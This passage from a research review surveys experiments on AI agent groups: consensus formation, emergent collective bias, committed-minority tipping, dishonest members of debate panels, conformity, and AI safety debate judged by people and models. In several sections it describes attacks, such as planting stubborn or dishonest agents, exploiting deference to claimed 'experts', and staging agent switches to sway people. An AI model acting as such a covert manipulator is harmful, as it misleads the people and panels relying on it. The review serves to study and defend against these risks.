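This evidence is hard to interpret because people were guessing whether their partner was an AI. They may have disliked a description first and then decided that an AI wrote it. Labelling partners as human or AI at random would show whether the label itself makes people resist.

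### Stubborn, accommodating and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues repeated the eight-agent game with different instructions. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, consensus fell a further 9.6%, and the agents' influence on the ideas in the descriptions, relative to their influence on the words, more than doubled. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, consensus did not change significantly, and the agents' relative influence on ideas fell by 43%. Stubborn agents therefore gained influence over the content but made agreement harder, so an attacker could use them either to shape a consensus or to block one.

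A smaller version of the model did less harm. With eight of these weaker agents, consensus was 0.725, slightly higher than in the all-human group. The weaker model described the figure inconsistently from round to round, so people had no fixed wording to move toward and converged with each other instead. Both versions are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer model might keep its wording more consistent, or it might adapt better to people.

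All of these results come from one group per condition, with eight groups and 127 people in total. The significance tests treat members or their descriptions as independent, although the members spent 40 rounds adapting to each other. Two all-human groups might easily differ by 8% by chance, so a difference of that size is weak evidence that adding three agents helps. The change in content is more convincing, because it was very large and matched how the agents described the figure from the start.

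The stakes were also low, since nobody had a reason to care whether the figure was a rabbit or a set of triangles. People would probably resist more if the agents' wording changed a policy they cared about.

### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

A group made up only of AI agents can develop a bias that none of them shows alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired 24 copies of a language model at random and had each choose a letter. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

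All four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. When there were ten letters to choose from, some letters won far more often than others, even in two models whose first choices showed no significant preference.

The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second. Neither rate differed significantly from 50%. In the third encounter, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

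This lean came from how the model responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had played Q and then M, without matching either time, chose M next 55% of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, an agent that had played them in the opposite order would have chosen M 45% of the time, but it chose M 85% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents playing M matched more often, and agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched, so the small lean grew until everyone used M. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed the lean.

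The same effect occurs with real words. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had populations choose between "her" and "his". Two models' populations converged on "her" and two on "his", although individual agents had nearly identical leanings at the start. Chance affected the outcome in small groups, but above a certain size, every population of a given model that reached a consensus chose the same word. Adding members to one of Condorcet's juries averages out their independent errors, but copies of a model share a bias, and adding more of them to these groups made that bias more certain to win.

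### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

To test how stable a convention was, Ashery and colleagues let a population settle on one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention could be as low as 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% for Llama 2 70B. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and a larger group than the others. One well-known experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%.

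The direction of the change matters as much as the model. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated that 3% of a large population of DeepSeek agents could switch it from one emotion word to another, while switching it back would take over 63%. They also found that a minority too small to impose a convention directly could sometimes do so by first moving the group to an intermediate one. Fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate step needed less total effort than the direct route, but a developer who tested only direct attacks could still overestimate how stable a convention was.

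Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about such games in training and may just be reproducing the known results. Ashery's team replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They argue that a model might remember from training to repeat a successful choice, but not which letter the group should settle on. They also argue that a model relying on memory should keep an established letter instead of switching to a minority's.

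Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that agents agreed on a name quickly partly because they all saw the options in the same order and shared a preference among them. When each agent saw its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters, so a shared order can't explain their results.

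Letters and names carry no opinions, but committed agents can also change the positions AI groups take on political issues. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed each of 50 agents in turn what all the others supported and asked it to pick a side. The probability of choosing side A closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right]$$

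- $m$ is the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone else supports B to 1 if everyone else supports A.
- $\beta$ is the strength of conformity.
- $h$ is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A.

For example, let $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks A about 60% of the time, so the group drifts toward A. But if 95% of the others support B, then $m=-0.9$ and the agent picks A only about 4% of the time. The group stays with B even though every member leans toward A.

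An attacker can exploit this by adding agents that always support one side. By the same formula, about 15 such agents could switch a group of 50 from A to B, and the group would keep supporting B after they left. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number needed could be less than 10% of the group on some issues. On others the change did not last. For example, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B returned to supporting renewable energy after 225 stubborn agents argued for the alternative and then left. Groups of this model could get stuck on the side they didn't favour on over 60% of the 100 issues, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

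These agents had little except each other to guide them, since they received no arguments or evidence and did not know which side they had supported before. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how easily agents with a real task would conform. It also included no people, so these thresholds do not show how large a committed minority of covert AI personas would need to be to sway a human discussion.

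### Dishonest members of a panel

An organisation might have several AIs discuss a question that has a correct answer before they vote on it. Members can correct each other during the discussion, but a dishonest member can also mislead the rest. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, using panels of three models solving maths problems. The models answered separately, then saw each other's answers and revised their own four times.

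Two members were always copies of the same model. The third was another copy, a different model answering honestly, or that different model instructed to defend a wrong answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, excluding the different model.

| Original model and task | Before discussion | After, with another copy | After, with an honest different model | After, with a dishonest different model |
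|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard problems | About 44% | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard problems | About 76% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | About 42% | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Copies of the same model gained nothing from talking to each other. An honest newcomer raised the Llama 70B members' accuracy by 29 points compared with the all-Llama panel. Replacing that newcomer with a dishonest one lowered their accuracy by 49 points, to 20 points below the all-Llama panel.

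Nilayam and colleagues present the damage as much smaller, because they focus on the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. In the Llama 70B panels that share was 89% with another copy, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the dishonest one. On this measure, adding a different model is worthwhile unless the chance that it is dishonest exceeds 98%. But the measure ignores how often members change their answers, and with the dishonest newcomer they did so over three times as often as with another copy. Using final accuracy instead, the break-even chance is

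$$\frac{29.3}{29.3+20.0}\approx 59\%$$

The same calculation gives about 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for Llama 1B. Weak models are therefore most at risk from an untrustworthy newcomer.

The study also tested whether a panel can recover when one of its members is already dishonest. The researchers took problems that every honest member had initially solved and counted how often at least one honest member ended up with a wrong answer. For Llama 70B, this happened on 13.6% of problems with no attacker and 30.8% with a dishonest copy in the panel. When the researchers replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the figure fell to 6.1%. GPT-4.1 panels also improved after the same replacement. But gpt-oss-120b is much better at maths than Llama 70B, and its own answers count toward the 6.1%, so the improvement may be due as much to its strength as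 to its being a different model. Repeating the test with a different model about as strong as Llama 70B would help separate these two explanations.

The quality of the dishonest member's argument made no consistent difference, perhaps because the others could check the maths. Persuasion may matter more when members can't check the argument themselves. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive dishonest agent lowered a panel's accuracy by 10–40%. Adding members or rounds of discussion did not reliably help. Letting models look up documents could make the attack stronger, because it made flawed arguments seem more credible.

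### What each protection costs

Voting without discussion is the simplest protection, because a dishonest member then can't change anyone else's answer. In the Llama 70B panels, this would have kept the honest copies at about 44% instead of letting them fall to 22%. But it would also have kept them from reaching 71% with an honest newcomer.

The gain from debate is often smaller. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that simple majority voting accounts for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to debate. For one small model, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven tests from 72% to 77%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories of why results differ. In one, debate between similar agents leaves their expected accuracy unchanged. For example, if two of three members are right and each then copies a member at random,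 two thirds of the answers will still be right on average. The other theory gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. The large gain from adding gpt-oss-120b suggests that having a member who knows more is such a condition.

Voting also counts the dishonest member's vote. If three independent members are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 78% of the time. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 49% of the time.

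Mixing models keeps the benefits of discussion and makes it less likely that one weakness affects every member. However, each additional developer is another party the organisation has to trust, and a different model may be worse. Different models also share many errors, as the panels of AI judges showed.

Outlier-resistant aggregation limits the influence of answers far from the rest, as the median does for numbers. For other kinds of answers, a system can give trusted members more weight or require a minimum level of agreement. Nilayam and colleagues mention such designs but did not test them. Their results suggest that these designs could discard correct answers, because when two Llamas make the same mistake and gpt-oss-120b is right, the correct answer is the outlier. If trusted members get more weight, an attacker could also earn trust honestly and then misuse it, as with weighted raters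 in Community Notes.

If the rule operates only after the discussion, a dishonest member may already have persuaded the others, so its answer will no longer be an outlier. Recording each member's answer before the discussion would help, as it does when people consult an AI. This would preserve honest corrections, but a person would have to review every reversal, honest or not.

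## Whether findings about human groups hold for AI

Many defences for AI panels, such as recording each member's answer before a discussion, resemble advice for human committees. That advice might not apply when AI is involved, because AI agents may behave differently in groups than people do, and people may respond differently to an AI than to another person. Researchers now also study deliberation using groups of AI agents playing people, which may be poor substitutes for real groups.

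Each of these comparisons needs its own standard. AI groups behave like human groups if the same change in circumstances, such as adding a dissenter, moves both in the same direction and by a similar amount. Showing that both make mistakes isn't enough. People respond to an AI as they do to a person if the same message has the same effect whether they think an AI or a person sent it. A simulated group can stand in for a real one only if it reproduces how often real groups agree, stay divided and get things wrong, including groups that weren't used to tune the simulation.

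### Sharing what only one member knows

Human groups often miss the best option in a hidden profile because members don't pool the facts they hold separately. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests whether AI groups do the same, using a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Li, Naito and Shirado wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time when given every fact and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's facts.

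In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out West City and East Town, which leaves the road to North Hill.

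Across 15 models, 30.1% of agents chose correctly after a discussion, whereas a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best groups, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%. Li and colleagues also compared 24 groups of four people with groups of GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks:

| Members who chose correctly | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact from the start |
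|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. This doesn't show that AI groups are worse in general, since groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached 88.9% in a later test that appears to use the same three tasks. The conditions also differed, as people could chat freely for 15 minutes while agents had to keep each message to one or two sentences.

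The AI groups failed mainly because agents didn't volunteer what they knew. When the researchers added each agent's facts to its first message on 18 tasks, accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human groups seem to have a further problem, since many in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong city even after mentioning enough facts to identify the best one. Forcing members to share everything might therefore fix an AI panel but not a human committee. The tasks also differed, since the village facts ruled options out, whereas the city facts had to be added up.

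Sharing everything may be impractical outside an experiment, because nobody knows in advance which facts matter. Li and colleagues also tried a lighter procedure, in which each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up and voted. Accuracy reached 73% to 80% in three models, compared with 4% to 17% without the procedure. But the size of the gain may depend on the set-up, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 17% without the procedure here, had scored 55% without it on the full benchmark.

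### Following a wrong majority

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment on conformity, a volunteer had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after one or more actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers gave the wrong answer 2.8% of the time with one actor, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three.

Dominic Abrams and colleagues added group identity to this design in 1990. People who answered in public followed a wrong majority from their own group 58% of the time, and one from an opposing group 8% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compares these figures with a baseline of 32%. It gives the same rate for Asch, so the baseline may come from his experiment. If it does, the size of each shift is uncertain.

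Soffer and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on 12 open models. The prompt showed each model seven other participants giving the same wrong answer to a text version of Asch's line comparison or to a problem in science or logic. It also assigned everyone to a group by an arbitrary colour, by model family or by whether they were human or AI. The researchers counted a model as conforming if it switched from the answer it gave alone to the majority's wrong one.

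| Source of the wrong majority | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models showed the same tendency as people, but much more weakly, and reasoning before answering removed most of the effect. The human and model rates aren't directly comparable, because the human experiments used an obvious perceptual judgment and the models' rates are averages over nine tasks. The type of group also mattered. Conformity fell to 4.2% when the majority had an opposing colour, but was 11.8% when the majority was human, which was not significantly below the baseline.

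Models differed more clearly from people when one participant gave the right answer. In Asch's experiment, such an ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When models answered without reasoning first, an ally from the same group as the majority made no difference. An ally from the model's own group helped a little against a majority from the other group, lowering conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. But when the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. In a panel of AIs from several developers, an honest dissenter could therefore push the others further toward a mistake. This increase in conformity disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

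### Social pressure and claims of expertise

People conform partly because others may know better (informational conformity) and partly to avoid disapproval (normative conformity). A secret ballot should weaken only the normative kind, so *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a vote was secret.

Each model read that it was in a meeting to choose a fruit to display and that it preferred, for example, apples, while the colleagues it had asked preferred bananas. With four such colleagues, four of the six models switched to their choice more often when the prompt described the vote as public. Adding that the vote would count in a performance review increased conformity in five. GPT-5.1 conformed hardly any more when the vote was public but much more when the review was added, and neither change affected Llama 3.1 8B.

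These changes resemble human behaviour, but they don't show that a model fears disapproval. A sentence about a performance review signals that the vote has consequences, and a model may continue the scenario as a person in a story would. The evidence is also weaker than 120 runs per condition suggests, because most of the runs are far from independent. Three of the six models ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model usually repeats the same answer, and two ran at 0.1, which adds little variety.

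Claims of expertise had a larger effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer was right half the time. When nine sources gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave the same answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were described as experts and 16.0% if they were described as other models. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

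The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any advice. Attributing the advice to "other LLMs" therefore added only about five percentage points to the error rate, while attributing it to "experts" added about 25. On moral questions, the models followed wrong advice attributed to experts 64% of the time.

Deferring to nine experts is reasonable, and the models could not have detected that these experts were wrong half the time. But an attacker can easily exploit this deference by adding the word "expert" to a false claim. Soffer and colleagues found a similar weakness. When they described the other participants as "safety-aligned", conformity to a wrong majority rose from 13.3% to 19.6%, although nothing in the experiment verified the label.

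### People facing an AI majority

Experiments that replaced Asch's actors with robots have conflicting results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one that found significant conformity and another that did not. Reviewing this research, Tsuchiya and Baba report that people generally feel less social pressure from machines, though the pressure can grow when a robot looks or behaves more like a person.

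*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI influence on moral judgments. Three groups of about 40 people considered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors, four of whom answered first. The other two groups heard recordings presented as an AI, which gave only an answer in one group and added a sentence or two of reasons in the other. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI gave answers that went against common moral views.

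On the study's scale, where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The scale is hard to interpret because the paper derives its reference answers from a control group whose views the scripts were meant to contradict. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gave reasons was as influential as a human majority, since the two scores did not differ significantly. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.19 to 0.40, and its upper end is nearly as large as the 0.44 gap between the actors and the AI that gave no reasons.

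The comparison also changed several things at once. The human group had six people, there was one AI, and the actors gave no reasons. Participants might have followed six people who gave reasons more than they followed the AI, or followed a single person less.

After answering aloud, each participant wrote down an answer privately. With the actors, the spoken and written answers differed in 56% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. This suggests that the actors mostly changed what people were willing to say aloud. A secret ballot could remove much of that pressure, but it would do little to reduce the influence of an AI whose reasons had changed people's minds.

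In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people chat with three GPT-4o agents. On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one agent opposed them and two agreed. In a third version, the two supportive agents switched sides one after the other, and people ended the discussion more confident than those who had faced a single opponent throughout. An operator who controls several agents could stage such a switch.

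Differences were smaller on questions about values. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted and held on to their opinions more firmly. The experiment shows that agreement among AIs can influence people, but no participants faced human opponents, so it can't show whether agreement among AIs is as influential as agreement among people.

An ally does seem to help people hold to their answers when AIs disagree with them. In Tsuchiya and Baba's own experiment, people who were right kept their answers far more often when one of three AI advisers agreed with them. In this respect, people facing AIs behave more like Asch's volunteers than AI agents facing each other do.

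### A replay of real discussions

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares simulated groups with records of real groups that discussed the Wason card task in a text chat. In one version of the task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

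Shao set aside 100 of the 500 groups for the test and used the others only to tune the simulation. An agent, a copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, represented each person in a group. It started with the answer the person had given before the discussion and had instructions to defend it. It didn't see the correct answer or anything the real group had said. Shao ran the model in a chat mode and in a mode that reasons before answering.

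In this study, a group reached consensus if every member ended with the same selection of cards, right or wrong. Consensus is hard to measure even in the real groups because about a fifth of participants never posted a message. The consensus rate was 24% when Shao counted these participants' last recorded selections and 57% when Shao ignored them. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, it was 51.1%.

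The agents that replayed those 45 groups reached consensus 85.2% of the time in chat mode, 34 points above the human groups (95% interval 19 to 49), and 95.6% in reasoning mode, 44 points above (30 to 59). Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. The preregistered comparison used all 100 groups and showed even larger gaps, partly because real participants stayed silent and agents almost never did. A separate comparison using only the answers people had submitted showed nearly the same gaps as the 45 groups.

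Shao also tested several explanations on all 100 groups:

| Version of the simulation | Consensus, chat mode | Consensus, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Discussion continues after agreement | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Words replace the letters and numbers | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| Discussion continues, but agents can't see each other's messages | 31.0% | 91.0% |

Ending discussions as soon as agents agreed did not cause the excess. The models' familiarity with the original puzzle did not cause it either, since they still agreed when the cards showed words such as "maple" and "lantern". But familiarity affected what they agreed on. In reasoning mode, the share of groups that agreed on the correct cards fell from 84% to 25%, while the share that agreed on a wrong selection rose from 12% to 74%. The new rule was also less natural, so the agents may have misunderstood it in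 the same way.

In chat mode, the agents' messages produced most of the agreement. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly reached the same answer separately, and only 17% kept their assigned answers throughout the original simulation. Calling this agreement consensus is misleading, because an agent that solves the puzzle afresh is no longer playing the person whose wrong answer it was assigned.

Qwen3-14B, an open model from a developer other than DeepSeek, showed the same problem. When it replayed the same 100 groups, it reached consensus 65.7% of the time, which is still above every estimate for the real groups.

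An error of this size could lead a developer who tests a facilitator on simulated groups to discard a useful tool. Suppose the facilitator resolves half of the disagreements that would otherwise remain. Consensus would then rise from 51% to 76% in the 45 real groups, but only from 85% to 93% in their chat-mode replays.

Shao also replayed a classroom discussion of the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, in which the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. With only 20 students in five groups, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the error can change direction with the topic, in which case subtracting 34 points from every simulated result would not correct it.

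Simulations of larger societies are harder to check because there may be no real society with the same members. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used six models to run 991 simulations of 100 agents with different mixes of personality. Every simulated society also discussed a neutral topic. If agents give extreme answers on that topic too, the cause may be how the model uses a rating scale rather than political division. This check found such an artifact in one measure that had failed to replicate across models. The paper also cites evidence that effects in simulated societies can disappear or reverse when researchers enforce basic principles of experimental design.

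### Judging the same debate

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed way to supervise AIs that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks one answer. If weaker AIs react to arguments differently from people, a test with AI judges won't show how well debate works with human judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

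| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss. People improved the most, but three of the four AI judges in the table were still much more accurate than people after the debate. Those three models had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training. Based on the percentages, there were about 92 human judges, too few to establish that 57.6% is better than guessing.

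The researchers assigned half of the AI judges a false view of the topic and half a true one, to give them beliefs they could correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51%. But the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that did not change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

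Hearing both sides seems to have mattered for people. When they questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining judgments also helped. Pooling the votes of people who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

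For AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on the makeup of the panel. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a lone member with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed several models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference.

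### Reasons for caution

Some of these experiments, such as Asch's lines and Wason's cards, are so famous that a language model's training data probably includes accounts of them. A model might resist a wrong majority because it recognises the test, or conform because people in the published accounts did. Barrie and Törnberg raised a similar objection to the experiments on AI conventions. Rewriting a task helps by making it less familiar, but it can also change the difficulty, as Shao's version with words shows.

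Small changes to a prompt can also produce or remove an effect. One sentence about a public vote was enough to do this in Bito and colleagues' study, and asking for reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues told one of four agents to disagree with the others. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% in GPT-4.1 groups and fell from 88.9% to 30.6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. Averaging across models would hide these opposite effects.

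Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But better reasoning doesn't guarantee better group behaviour, since GPT-5 versions did little better than GPT-4.1 mini at pooling facts. When a developer updates a hosted model, other researchers may be unable to repeat the original experiment, which is why Shao published the transcripts.

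| Finding about people | Result in AI groups | Result for people facing AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups fail to pool facts that members hold separately | Most models fail too, but nearly succeed when forced to share | AI facilitators draw out more facts, with mixed effects on decisions | Good for the failure itself; weak for the human comparison, which covers three tasks |
| People follow a unanimous wrong majority | Models do so, at rates that vary widely | People move toward AIs that agree with each other, mainly on factual questions | Good that it happens; weak on whether AIs influence people as much as other people do |
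| One ally greatly reduces conformity | An ally from the model's own group helps a little against an opposing group's majority; other allies make no difference or, if models don't reason first, can backfire | One AI that agrees helps people keep a correct answer | Moderate; the AI groups and the people did different tasks |
| People follow their own group more than an opposing one | Same direction, with much smaller effects | Not tested in these studies | Moderate for models; the human baseline is uncertain |
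| People conform in public without changing their minds | Four of six models conform more when a vote is public | Spoken and private answers almost always match | Weak; one trivial choice for models and one small study of people |
| Groups often remain divided after discussion | Simulated groups agree too often on a logic puzzle | Does not apply | Strong for this puzzle and the two models tested; weak for other topics |
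| Hearing opposing arguments can correct mistakes | AI judges improve, stay the same or get worse, depending on the model | People improve after reading an AI debate | Moderate; final human accuracy is still close to guessing |
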